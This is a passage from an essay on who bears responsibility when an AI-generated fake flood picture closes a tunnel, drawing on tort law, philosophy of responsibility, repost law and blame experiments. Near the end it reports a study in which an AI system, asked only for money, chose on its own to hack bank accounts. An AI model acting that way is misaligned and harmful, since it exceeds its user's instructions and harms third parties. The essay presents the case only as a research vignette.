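If the precaution removes only part of the risk, only that part belongs on the right-hand side.

Suppose a picture that somebody acts on as evidence causes £10,000 of harm on average, counting inspections and lost time. Ana's picture has a 1 in 100,000 chance of this, so its expected harm is 10p. Having the model write "AI joke" across it would have taken her ten seconds, worth 5p at £18 an hour, and would have spoiled the joke a little, say by another 6p. If the label would stop half of all such mistakes, that 11p would prevent only 5p of expected harm, so she can reasonably ignore the risk. Ben's expected harm is £100. Retyping the caption would also have taken him ten seconds, and if it too would stop half the mistakes, he saved 5p of effort at an expected cost to other people of £50.

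English judges have excused people for ignoring small risks, within limits. In *Bolton v Stone*, which the judges in *McManus* discussed, a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and badly injured a woman on a quiet road. Balls had reached the road about six times in 28 years, so the club could foresee that one might hit somebody, but the House of Lords held that the chance was so small that it was reasonable to do nothing. Lord Reid later explained, in a second case about the *Wagon Mound* fire, that ignoring even a tiny risk requires a valid reason, such as the expense of removing it. He thought the cricket case would have gone the other way if the activity had been unlawful. Making a captioned joke is a legitimate activity, and Ana has a valid reason not to stamp hers, since a stamp would spoil it. A hoaxer could not justify leaving off a label by saying that it would ruin the hoax.

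If strangers act on one image in 100,000 as evidence, a provider whose model makes 5 million images a day should expect 50 cases a day, with £500,000 of harm. The chance of a day without a case is about 2 in 10²². Ana could make an image every day for fifty years and still have only about a one in six chance of ever causing a case.

A large total of expected harm does not by itself show that the provider must take precautions. A company that owned thousands of cricket grounds like the one in *Bolton v Stone* would expect a ball to hit somebody fairly regularly. But each fence would cost as much and prevent as little as it would if the company owned only one ground, so if one fence isn't worth building, the others aren't either.

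Software is different because a provider can write the code for a mark once and apply it to every image for almost nothing. This saves Ana ten seconds, but a visible mark still spoils the joke. If each user would pay 6p to avoid a visible mark, marking 5 million images costs users £300,000 a day to prevent £250,000 of harm, so on these figures a visible mark on every image is a bad idea.

But a provider can also sort images. Suppose that 1% of its output, or 50,000 images a day, is realistic pictures of emergencies in real places, and that these pictures account for 40 of the 50 daily cases. Each day, marking only these pictures would cost users £3,000 and prevent £200,000 of harm. A provider that knew this and still left them unmarked would be in a much worse position than Ana.

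Ana's picture belongs in that 1%, where the average risk is one in 1,250 rather than one in 100,000. If she had posted it publicly, she should have written the words across it, according to the formula. She could count on a lower risk because she had captioned it and chosen eight people to see it. The provider generally doesn't know either of those things, but unlike Ana, it can estimate how often flood pictures are later taken as evidence.

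### Expecting a number and foreseeing a person

Someone can know that 50 pictures will mislead people today without knowing which ones. Knowing the number is enough foresight for negligence, because the *Wagon Mound* rule requires a person to foresee only the kind of harm, and nobody is better placed than a provider to foresee this kind.

A provider does not knowingly mislead people merely because it is practically certain that its images will mislead some of them. A large carmaker is practically certain that people will die in its cars this year, but few would say that it knowingly kills them. A comment in the third Restatement of Torts limits intent in a similar way, allowing it to be inferred from near certainty only when the harm will befall a particular victim or a small group in one area. Without some such limit, a company would become guiltier just by growing, and could avoid guilt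 by splitting into many small companies that each expected few cases.

Because of the statistic, the provider can't claim, as Ben might, that it never thought of the danger, so it has to argue that the precautions it skipped weren't worth taking. If a cheap and effective precaution was available, the failure looks more like recklessness than negligence.

Even so, the drivers outside the tunnel would struggle to prove that the provider caused their delay. Courts usually require a claimant to show that care by the defendant would more likely than not have prevented the harm. In the example, a mark prevents half of the cases, so the chance that it would have prevented any single closure is exactly 50%, which falls just short. The provider could be responsible for about 20 avoidable mistakes a day among its emergency pictures and liable for none of them. If the mark worked 60% of the time, and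 every other part of the claim succeeded, the same reasoning would make the provider liable for all 40, including the 16 that a mark would not have prevented. A regulator could avoid the problem by judging the provider's decision about marking instead of each closure, because the statistic describes the overall effect of that decision.

That changes once somebody reports a particular picture. If the road authority sends Ana's picture to the provider and asks whether its model made it, the provider no longer has to guess which of the day's 5 million images is causing trouble. It can check for its hidden mark and reply with little effort, and a delay would keep a particular queue of drivers waiting.

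## Dividing responsibility when many people contribute

When the drivers complain, everyone in the tunnel case has an excuse that is at least partly true. Even the provider can say that its model drew what Ana asked for, and the road authority can say that it couldn't risk sending cars into a flood. If the drivers accept every excuse, nobody is held responsible for the two hours they lost.

### Many hands

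Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson described it in government in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is in charge or the whole organisation. Thompson thought both responses distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each official had caused and whether that official had acted freely and knowingly.

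Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in a 1996 essay, which *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) updates for machine learning. On her account, people are to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault. When many people build a system, the person closest to an accident may have caused the harm without being at fault, because others may have made the important decisions. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. One operator had learned to ignore the machine's cryptic error messages because most had nothing to do with safety.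 Any one of these failures might not have killed anyone on its own.

Thompson argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) that some of the difficulty comes from describing the harm too broadly. Perhaps no single person caused an oil spill, but somebody failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the same way, there is no good answer to who closed the tunnel, but it is easy to say who showed the picture to strangers without its caption. Thompson also limits the excuse of ignorance. An executive can be responsible without foreseeing which drilling team will cut corners, because corner-cutting is common enough that any competent executive should plan for it.

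Even so, Thompson accepts that some harm may be left over after everyone has taken a fair share of the blame. Much is left over in the tunnel case, because Ben's lapse was small and a whole queue of drivers suffered for it. Thompson proposes that investigators separate individual mistakes from defects in the organisation, then appoint named people to watch for those defects, so that everyone knows who is to blame next time. A provider or a road authority could do this. Ana, Ben and Carla can't, because they don't belong to any organisation that could appoint somebody, and Ana and Carla have never met.

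### Full responsibility for everyone

The philosopher Luciano Floridi is interested in harms that come about although nobody did anything wrong. Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, argues that ethics has neglected them because it looks for bad intentions. Ana meant to amuse her friends, and her picture led to a closure, but it doesn't follow that she meant to close anything. Adding Ben's intentions to hers doesn't produce an intention to close the tunnel either. Floridi therefore starts from the people who suffer the harm and works backwards:

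1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify the network of people and systems that caused it.
3. Treat every member of the network as equally and fully responsible by default.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat the process until the result is acceptable.

He takes the backwards step from the training of neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, the training procedure passes the error back through the connections and adjusts them. In a society, laws, codes of conduct and incentives make the adjustments. He also borrows from strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people, such as the keepers of certain animals and the makers of defective products, pay for damage without proof of fault.

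Anyone who can show that they weren't involved drops out of the network. Seven of Ana's eight friends could do so by showing that they never forwarded the picture. The rule should also be common knowledge, which in logic means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public announcement can achieve this. If all the members know beforehand that they will all answer for a harm, Floridi expects them to restrain themselves and each other, which may prevent it.

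Floridi says that his purpose is to prevent harm and put it right, and that legal penalties are a separate matter. For the tunnel, the most sensible reading of full responsibility is that each of the four members must do whatever it takes to correct the mistake, and that a phone call from any of them can fulfil this duty for all. Full responsibility would sound harsh if it meant that each member owed the drivers full compensation.

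He illustrates the idea with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the court held all three cyclists entirely responsible when a third joined a pair, even though it seems natural to blame only the newcomer. Each of them could very easily have put things right. In a 1931 case, up to three boats could moor side by side on the river Merwede, and a fourth had tied up next to them. The court held only the fourth responsible, because it would have been much harder for the other three to do anything about it.

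So responsibility depends on how easily each person can prevent or undo the harm, which is a more useful test than Floridi's default. When Ben posts the picture, Ana is like one of the moored boats, because she has no control over the copy on his phone and doesn't know what he is doing with it. Ben is like the fourth boat. After that, Ben and Carla are like the cyclists, since either can delete a post in seconds. The platform could label or remove every copy at once if somebody told it about the joke. Once Ana hears about the closure, she is no longer like a boat hemmed in by others, because she could message the road authority in a minute.

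de Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, divides responsibility in a similar way within companies. The word "workslop" refers to AI-generated work that looks adequate but lacks substance, so that a colleague has to redo it. Managers control workloads, deadlines and rules about AI, while workers control how carefully they check what they pass on, and each should answer for what they control. De Fine Licht adds that producing workslop can be wrong without the worker being to blame, for instance when the workload left no time for checking. The provider resembles the manager in this respect, because it chooses whether pictures carry a mark by default, and Ben resembles the worker.

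Floridi concedes that it may seem unfair to hold people responsible for something they never intended. He answers that some of this unfairness is tragic and unavoidable, and that people who know the rule in advance can act on it. But advance notice makes a rule fairer only for people who can do something about the danger. Cyclists can see a third rider coming, but Ana can't see Ben's post, so knowing the rule wouldn't help her much unless she gave up such jokes.

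Floridi also considers this sort of excessive caution. Some cyclists might refuse to ride in pairs, and careful people might end up making room for reckless ones. He replies that reckless people would still be answerable for their recklessness, that careful people would put pressure on them, and that responsibility could vary with each person's ability to avoid the harm. The last reply is sensible, but it is a large concession, because the members of the network would no longer be equally responsible and the default would only be a place to start asking questions.

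Floridi answers the charge that his scheme is unrealistic by pointing out that people already blame chief executives and ministers for mistakes they knew nothing about. But those leaders can give orders and are usually paid to carry the risk, and Ana has neither advantage. It is also hard to decide what belongs in the network. Floridi calls the second step conceptually uncontroversial and leaves the theory of causation for later work, but much depends on that theory. Ana's phone and the tunnel were both necessary for the closure, and nobody wants to hold the phone's manufacturer fully responsible. Floridi's scheme is therefore good for finding everyone who might help correct a mistake, but it measures blame poorly.

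### Joining in

Christopher Kutz offers a different reason to hold each person responsible for the whole, which is that each intentionally joined a common project, whether or not their own contribution changed the result. In *Complicity* (2000) he discusses the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference. He argues that the crews are still accountable because each of them intentionally took part in destroying the city.

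This would apply if Ben and two friends agreed to fool the town and posted the picture from three accounts. Each would be answerable for the closure, even if the road authority had seen only one of the posts. But in the original story, Ana, Ben and Carla had no common project. Ana wanted to amuse eight people, Ben probably wanted to amuse more, and Carla wanted to keep drivers safe. Kutz saw that his theory had more difficulty with harms such as pollution, which people cause collectively without acting together.

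In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Iris Marion Young asks what shoppers owe to the workers who make their clothes in sweatshops. The shoppers have broken no law and may never have heard of the factory, but their purchases help to keep the system going. Young doesn't blame them for the past, but she argues that this connection gives them a shared responsibility to help change the system. They can meet it only by acting with others, and it is greater for people who have more power over the system and for those who benefit from it.

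A two-hour closure is too brief for Young's model, which she designed for lasting injustices. In her foreword to Young's book, Martha Nussbaum also argued that people who ignore a responsibility for long enough should be to blame for ignoring it, whereas Young seems to let them start afresh every day. With that correction, the model is useful for thinking about how people make and share pictures generally. Anyone who posts pictures has some reason to support better labelling, and companies that profit from image models have a stronger one. A company that promised for years to improve its labels and didn't would be to blame for the delay.

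### One more fake

The harm that best fits Young's model is the gradual loss of trust in recordings, to which many people each contribute a little. The odds formula and its invented figures illustrate how little. With one convincing fake in every 10,000 dry days, a picture justified about 83% confidence in a flood. If a second fake appears in that period, that confidence falls to about 71%. But if a hundred fakes are already circulating, it is about 4.8%, and one more lowers it by less than 0.05 percentage points.

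The claim that one more fake makes no difference is closest to the truth when fakes have already done most of the damage. Blaming people only for the difference they made would have the strange result that the early users of image models, who had the least reason to expect trouble, would be blamed most, and almost everyone since would be excused.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if its own effect is imperceptible. He imagined a thousand torturers who each press a button that increases their victims' pain by too little for anyone to notice, although together they cause agony. His torturers know what the others are doing, however, whereas most people who post a funny picture aren't thinking about the general reliability of photographs.

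*Distributed Morality in an Information Society* (Floridi, 2012) describes a case closer to theirs. A driver speeds on a motorway without an accident because other drivers keep their distance and brake in time. On Floridi's account, the driver is still at fault for relying on everyone else to absorb the risk, and the road would become unusable if they all drove like that. Someone who posts a realistic fake without a label relies on other people's restraint in the same way, since a fake picture of a flood fools viewers only while most pictures of floods are real. This fault doesn't depend on how many fakes already exist. Only Ben could be at fault in this way, because Ana's friends knew her picture was a joke and had no reason to trust photographs less afterwards.

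### The same picture, two outcomes

Suppose that on the same evening Dev, in another town, makes a picture of his local tunnel flooded, adds the same caption and sends it to eight friends, none of whom posts it. By the next day Ana is dealing with an angry road authority, and Dev has forgotten the picture. They did the same thing, but the outcomes differed because of chance.

Philosophers call this moral luck, after a pair of essays by Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams in the 1970s. Nagel began with the widely accepted principle that we can fairly judge people only for what they control. He then compared two drunk drivers who swerve onto the pavement, one of whom kills a pedestrian. Almost everyone blames that driver far more, even though both were equally reckless. Nagel couldn't give up either the principle or the practice of blaming people more when the outcome is worse. Applied strictly,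 the principle would leave hardly anything to judge, because people don't fully control their temperaments or the situations they face.

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander won't. Other people will rightly tell him that he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and drove on. Ana, who took reasonable care, is more like the lorry driver than like Nagel's drunk drivers. They are a better comparison for Ben and for another man who carelessly posts a similar picture that only ten people see.

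In "The Case Against Moral Luck" (2007), David Enoch and Andrei Marmor argue that luck doesn't change how much blame anyone deserves, so the two careless posters are equally to blame, and so are the two drunk drivers. People who take this view need to explain why the one who causes harm seems more to blame. One explanation is that in real life nobody knows exactly how carelessly two people behaved, and a death suggests that the driver who caused it was more careless. Another is that a bad outcome gives the person who caused it new duties, which are easy to confuse with extra blame.

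Their view has the uncomfortable consequence that if Ben deserves criticism, so does everyone whose unlabelled fake went unnoticed, though nobody ever criticises them. But the alternative seems worse, because if the closure made Ben a worse person, his character would depend on whether a stranger named Carla happened to be looking at her phone.

Tony Honoré, Hart's co-author on causation, argued in "Responsibility and Luck" (1988) that people who act are in effect betting on how things will turn out. They take the credit when a choice goes well, even if luck helped, so they must also accept the loss when it goes badly. Honoré thought this fair because competent people gain more from it than they lose over a lifetime. What he called outcome responsibility may require somebody to apologise, explain or compensate without implying that they did anything wrong.

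On this view Ana and Dev are equally good people, but Ana has a job to do that Dev doesn't. She might object that the closure isn't her outcome, because Ben's choice came in between, and a free and informed act by someone else can break the causal chain. Even if she is right, she has information that the road authority needs, and she can stop the harm with almost no effort. A passer-by with the same information should make the call too, but Ana has the additional reason that the picture is hers.

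### What the maker owes afterwards

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. It spread much faster than he had expected and disabled machines across the early internet. Morris and a friend sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop it, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case to discuss whether inexperience with a new technology affects what counts as negligence. In 1988 it probably did to some extent. Today nobody who released a worm could use surprise at its speed as an excuse, and that excuse is becoming weaker for people who release realistic synthetic pictures of emergencies.

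Morris was right to send a correction, and Ana can do so much more easily because she has the original message, with its caption and the time she sent it, which is better proof than a detector's estimate. She should contact the road authority first, because drivers are waiting, and then ask Ben to delete his post or restore the caption. She can also reply to Carla's post. She should explain where the picture came from as well as say that it is fake, because people tend to keep believing a story when a correction leaves part of it unexplained. If she posts the picture again, she should write "AI joke" across it to avoid adding another unlabeled copy.

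Ana's duty begins only when she learns what has happened. Somebody who sends a captioned joke to eight friends needn't track where it goes online, but someone who posts a realistic fake to thousands of followers should look at the replies for a day or two. Ana doesn't have to find every copy, because she can't remove them. She may also want to avoid publicity, since online crowds can be vicious and the person who comes forward is the easiest to blame. She can instead tell the road authority privately, which would reopen the tunnel just as quickly.

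Ben's duty is at least as strong, because the false impression came from his post. But neither may wait for the other to call. If both know about the closure and each assumes the other has called, the many hands problem recurs even though both know what to do.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Honoré's bet is fair only if the person responsible for bad outcomes also gets the credit for good ones. This may not be true for AI content. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, asked 1,802 people in the UK, the US, China and Singapore about a fictional blogger called Robin. Some read that Robin had written a post by hand, using information from the internet. Others read that Robin had used a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or a model further trained on Robin's own earlier writing. In every version, Robin skimmed the post and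 published it. The post turned out to contain either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated, from 0 to 100, how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

A programming error spoiled the handwritten version in Singapore. In the other three countries, using a standard model instead of writing by hand changed the average ratings as follows:

| Country | Credit for a helpful post | Blame for a harmful post |
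|---|---|---|
| UK | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| US | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher, possibly by chance |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower, possibly by chance |

People who use a standard model thus get less credit when things go well, but are not clearly blamed less when things go badly. Training the model on Robin's own writing restored most of the credit in the UK and the US, and made little difference to blame in most places. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* reports a similar gain in credit for paintings, from two studies with 774 people in the UK. Ana typed a sentence into an ordinary image model. If her picture had become a famous joke, many people would have said the model did the work, but they would still blame her for the closure.

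The experiment doesn't fit her case exactly. Robin both generated the post and published it without proper checking, combining the roles of Ana and Ben, and nobody in the story copied the post into a new setting. One American participant said, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." Unlike Robin, Ana never published what she generated. Earp and colleagues also collected the data in the summer of 2023, when many people had barely used a language model.

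Some people blame the model itself. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, and warned that people who find one explanation for a harm stop looking for others. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two of four invented cases, one of which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice. The jurors divided the fault, in percentages, among the victim, the company, the user and the AI system. Of the 190 whose answers passed the checks in both cases, 69 gave the AI system a share in at least one case.

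The researchers then told the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user rather than to the company. Jurors who simply scale up everyone else's share also give the victim and the user a little more, so this figure exaggerates the problem. When the researchers allowed for that, 26 of 95 judgements still moved extra blame onto the victim or the user. Having many contributors can therefore lead to blaming the wrong people as well as to blaming nobody. In the tunnel case, the road authority might end up with the model's share because it believed the picture.

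In other respects the jurors were fairly sensible. They also judged whether each party had caused the harm, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. A party that scored higher on these questions received at least as much fault as a lower-scoring one in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the shares had been assigned at random. The Dutch judges reasoned about the boats in roughly the same way. The results don't support Floridi's equal shares, since parties with identical scores received similar percentages only 37% of the time.

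How much people blame a model also depends on how much it decided. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described to participants an AI system that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to steal it, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. Mentioning the system's developer reduced the causal role that participants gave the user, but not the role they gave the AI. Ana told the model exactly what to draw, so these results suggest that most people would blame her more than the software, although a joke picture is very different from bank theft. A reporter's wording could change that, since in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* people gave an AI system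 more responsibility for an artwork when the description presented the system as an artist than when it presented the system as an artist's tool.

In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content made with AI. Only 12% put the platform first, according to Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026). People may be ranking whoever made the content above whoever hosted it, which is reasonable if the maker meant harm but much less so if, like Ana, the maker did not.

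People also tend to judge their own part leniently. The Star's *Americans agree misinformation is a problem, poll shows* (2021) describes a survey by the Pearson Institute and the AP-NORC Center in which most Americans gave social media users a good deal of the blame for spreading misinformation, but few were very concerned that they might be responsible for any of it.

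## What people who share content answer for

Carla could say that she only pressed a button under somebody else's post. People who share false content often defend themselves this way, and whether the defence holds depends on what a person does by reposting something.

### What a repost does

In October 2019 Donald Trump retweeted a user called Lynn Thomas, who had written that the Democrats were the only ones interfering in US elections. Most readers would assume that Trump agreed. On the endorsement view, a repost expresses agreement, like answering "True that!", so reposters vouch for the content much as if they had written it.

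Marsili, in *Retweeting*, argues that this can't be right, because people can withdraw the apparent endorsement without contradicting themselves. Trump could have said that he only wanted his followers to see what Thomas had written. Few would have believed him, but the explanation makes sense, whereas "I agree that peas are legumes, but I don't believe it" does not. Many journalists also state on their profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement, and readers understand them. But Marsili also notes that nobody would bother to write such a disclaimer if readers didn't usually assume endorsement.

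Marsili argues that reposting doesn't always hint at agreement, because much of what people repost, such as a photograph of a kitten, contains nothing to agree with. He compares reposting to pointing at a cinema billboard during a walk with friends, which asserts nothing but implies that the billboard is worth looking at. If a post seems to give information, the most likely reason to point at it is that the information is true, so reposting it implies that it is true unless the context suggests another reason.

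Ana's picture of a flooded road has no words, but unlike the kitten, it can mislead people about the road. By sharing it, Carla implied that the tunnel had flooded.

If Marsili is right, people who repost something they know to be false are like someone who misleads without lying. They deserve criticism, but they can always claim that they meant something else. Rini calls this "bent testimony", in which people take credit when a story they shared turns out to be true and deny having vouched for it when it doesn't. Reposting also takes almost no effort, and Marsili cites an estimate that people hadn't read the article in about 15% of their retweets of news links. Rini hoped that users would come to treat sharing as endorsement. Marsili agrees that this would make people more careful, but he thinks the kitten example shows that it's impossible.

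Ben can't use the billboard defence, because he didn't repost anything. A retweet shows the original post as its author wrote it, but Ben uploaded a new post that showed his followers no trace of Ana's joke. He alone decided what the post contained.

### Rules for a decision that takes seconds

Even if sharing is a kind of pointing, people still need to know when pointing is acceptable. Marin (2021), in *Sharing (mis) information on social networking sites*, argues that the rules depend on where people share. Sharing a painting in a group for funny memes suggests that it is funny, while sharing it in a group for art lovers suggests that it is good. On a public feed, where these contexts mix, nobody can be sure which rule applies.

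Record and Miller (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *People, posts, and platforms*. The only general norm they can find is that people should share what is worth attention, which they admit is almost trivial. In some experiments, people shared stories they recognised as fake if the stories would have been interesting had they been true. In others, people held back to protect their reputations. This uncertainty gives people an excuse when a post gets them into trouble. In 2020 the Israeli journalist Shimon Riklin tweeted that a Jerusalem hotel had refused him entry because he wasn't one of the protesters against the prime minister. When the hotel replied that its cameras showed he had never tried to enter, he said the tweet was a joke.

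Record and Miller tie responsibility to what people can do in practice, which is a good test for a private user who has a few seconds to decide. A rule to share only what you know, like the one the philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed for assertions, is stricter, and people often break it for good reasons. A driver who sees brown water near the tunnel entrance should warn others before knowing how deep it is. The rule also wouldn't have stopped Carla, because she thought she did know.

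Another possible rule is to share only what you have checked. Suppose that a true flood warning does drivers ten times as much good as a false one does harm. Sharing an unchecked picture then does more good than harm if the chance that it is real is above about 9%. In the earlier invented example, that chance was 83% when fakes are rare and 5% when they are common, so Carla should warn people at once in the first case and stay silent in the second, but she can't easily tell which case she is in. She can, however, check the road authority's website in a minute and, if it has no news, write "not confirmed" above the picture.

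The easiest rule to follow is to keep the source attached, which a share button does automatically. This would have prevented Ben's mistake, but the source is often a person whom strangers may attack. Record and Miller describe a British public relations worker with about 170 followers who tweeted a joke in 2013 about AIDS and her own white privilege. Strangers read it as racist and shared it until she lost her job. The risk of such attacks gave Ben a good reason to leave out Ana's name, but not to leave out the word "joke".

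Marin's proposal covers both cases. People who share something publicly should say why, even if only in one word, such as "funny" or "outrageous". Someone who writes "true" has given testimony and should be ready to give reasons for it. Marin considers this less blameworthy than sharing without comment and then denying having believed the content. The word protects only the first audience, since it can be lost when the content is copied again, as Ana's caption was. Still, adding it would have taken Ben very little effort, and it would have given the road authority's staff a reason to doubt the picture if they had seen his post.

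### The law on repeating what others said

In 1830, the judges excused Weeks because Bryce had chosen to repeat his words, but they did not excuse Bryce. Defamation law ordinarily treats each repetition as a new publication, so whoever repeats a false and damaging statement is as liable for it as the first speaker. Booksellers and other distributors are liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, what they were selling. On social media, the ordinary rule can lead to enormous lawsuits. Marsili mentions the British politician Alistair McAlpine, whose 2012 case over libellous tweets could have had about 9,000 defendants.

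American law treats sharing online differently. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) bars courts from treating a "provider or user" of an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 2006, two doctors who ran websites about health fraud sued Ilena Rosenthal, who had posted a copy of an article she received by email. The article accused one of the doctors of stalking a radio producer. The doctors said that Rosenthal kept republishing messages like this after being warned that they were false.

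The judges held that Section 230 protected her anyway. They saw no workable way to separate active users from passive ones, and no basis for still holding distributors liable once they had been warned. They admitted the result had "troubling consequences", but said only Congress could change it. Until it does, people who are defamed online can recover damages only from the original source.

In *Debbie Banaian v. Ann Elizabeth Bascom & a* (2022), the Supreme Court of New Hampshire applied this to retweets. A student had hacked a school website and altered a teacher's page to suggest that she wanted sex with students and their parents. Another student tweeted a picture of the page, and others retweeted it. The teacher couldn't work for about six months. Her lawyers argued that "user" meant institutions such as libraries and colleges that gave people access to the early internet, but the court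 held that it means anyone who uses an online service.

The protection doesn't cover what sharers write themselves. *Section 230 Protects Retweeting* (2022), on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, describes a then-recent case in which a court refused it to someone sued over a comment they had added to a retweet. Ben added no words, but he cut the caption off Ana's picture. If the picture had defamed somebody, the usual answer would be to sue the original source, but Ana's original message was an obvious joke. A court would have to decide whether Ben created the false message by removing the caption. Rosenthal's case wouldn't settle that, because the accusation was already in the article she copied.

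Indian courts have taken nearly the opposite view. In February 2024 the Delhi High Court refused to end a criminal defamation case against Arvind Kejriwal, then Delhi's chief minister, who had retweeted a video criticising the online operation of the BJP, a rival party. According to Siasat's *Made mistake by retweeting video*, the court held that people who retweet defamatory content without a disclaimer should face criminal and civil liability. SCC Online's *'Retweeting' a defamatory imputation amounts to 'publication'* adds that the injured person may choose which retweet did the most harm. The judge also considered reach, writing that a chief minister's large following makes any retweet a form of "public endorsement or acknowledgement", according to Verdictum.

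When Kejriwal appealed, a Supreme Court judge remarked that a retweet might be an endorsement or might just pass on information, which is roughly what Marsili and his opponents disagree about. Kejriwal's lawyer conceded that retweeting the video had been a mistake. In a separate case, the Supreme Court told the actor and politician Kangana Ranaut that her post about the 2021 farmers' protest was more than a retweet because she had added to it, as reported in Verdictum's *Not A Simple Retweet, You Have Added Spice*. Indian and American judges thus agree that adding words matters, but disagree about how far a person is liable for only retweeting.

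Neither approach works well for synthetic content. Under the American rule, victims must pursue an original source they often can't find, as in the Lancaster, Minneapolis and ZDF cases. The Indian rule lets a complainant single out one person from thousands who did the same thing.

The distributor's standard, under which sharers answer for content only once they know or should know it is false, seems fairer. American judges rejected it mainly because of what it would do to platforms. In a 1997 case against the internet company America Online, a federal appeals court reasoned that anybody who disliked a post could complain about it, and that a company with a vast number of messages would delete the post to be safe. This problem is much less serious for Carla than for a company, because she would have only one message to read about one post.

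A caption can also show what a sharer knew. Section 230 doesn't cover copyright, and Rijo (2026) reports in *Tesla loses bid to dismiss copyright claim over Musk repost on X* that a claim against Tesla over a drone video survived partly because the original caption credited the video's owner. Ana's caption would count against Ben in the same way, because it shows he had every reason to know the picture was a joke.

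### Should the standard rise with reach?

A newspaper can check pictures that Carla can't, and it misleads more people if it doesn't. The Hand formula compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, so it can be used to estimate how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that one alarming picture in twenty is false, that each viewer of a false one loses 1p on average, and that a check catches half of the false ones. Checking then saves 0.025p per viewer. For a post that 200 people will see, it is worth spending up to 5p, or ten seconds at £18 an hour. For 12,000 viewers the limit is £3, or ten minutes. For a news programme with three million viewers it is £750, or about forty hours of work.

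These figures are also invented, but they can be used to answer the objection that a graded standard treats people unequally. Everyone follows the same rule, to take reasonable care, which means more care from people whose mistakes do more damage. Expertise matters for a similar reason, since experts can find errors faster and readers are more likely to trust what they share.

A better objection is that reach is hard to predict. Carla may have had only 200 followers, but one of them could have been the duty officer. She can be expected to plan only for a likely audience, so she would be largely excused even if the harm was great. Small accounts can also do as much damage together as a large one. A thousand people with 200 followers each reach as many readers as one person with 200,000, yet under the formula each owes only ten seconds. A graded standard therefore leaves a gap that better behavior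 by private users can't entirely fill.

A shortage of time is a good excuse for professionals only when the event is urgent, because newsrooms set many of their own deadlines. A broadcaster warning of a flood, for example, shouldn't wait forty hours. Fear of blame might lead public figures to stop showing real evidence, which would be a loss, but they can reduce the risk by saying where a picture came from and whether anyone has confirmed it.

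Britain's false communications offence exempts the media to protect journalism from prosecutors. Professional rules are supposed to hold journalists to account instead, so enforcing those rules matters more.

Ben has a small audience and no training, but on a graded standard neither excuses him, because he already knows that the picture is fake. He also has no reason to hurry, since he is only sharing a joke. He should have typed the caption again. Carla had seconds to decide, no special skill, and a believable picture of a dangerous road. She should have looked for an official notice or said that she wasn't sure. Her failure to do so is minor, but she should post a correction once she knows the picture is fake.

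Senator Durbin's staff had much less excuse, because they had time to prepare the speech and a fact-check was online before he posted it. A senator who holds up a picture in an argument is also asserting something, so Marsili's defence of people who merely point to a picture doesn't apply. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say on the Senate floor, so Durbin risked only his reputation. Raymond Thomas, the retired general who had posted the frame earlier, had no staff to check it, but his rank probably made people more willing to believe it.

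ZDF deserves the most blame among the sharers in the six cases. The Sora clip had a visible watermark, and viewers of an evening news programme assume its pictures show real events unless told otherwise. ZDF recalled the correspondent, but a correspondent doesn't control the deadlines or the final edit. The higher standard rests on having the time and means to check, so it applies first to the organisation that decides how much time and resources its journalists have.

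### When the platform chooses the audience

Ben chose a public feed, but on the largest platforms an algorithm chooses who sees a post there. Record and Miller think that it favours whatever holds people's attention. A picture of a flooded tunnel does that well. If the platform shows it to 50,000 people who don't follow Ben, the company has chosen that audience, so the share of responsibility that comes with reach should move to the company. This would also fill part of the gap that small accounts leave.

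Campbell (2026), in *Social-Media Companies Have a Duty to Remove Misinformation*, argues that companies should remove all misinformation, not just stop promoting it. They should start with the most harmful and eventually remove even minor errors, such as a wrong birth year for Taylor Swift. He argues that misinformation harms people's health and well-being, weakens democracy, makes true information harder to find, and serves as bait to keep people online. He rejects warning labels as a substitute because some users will ignore them. The experiments on labels partly support him, since viewers still believed much of what they saw.

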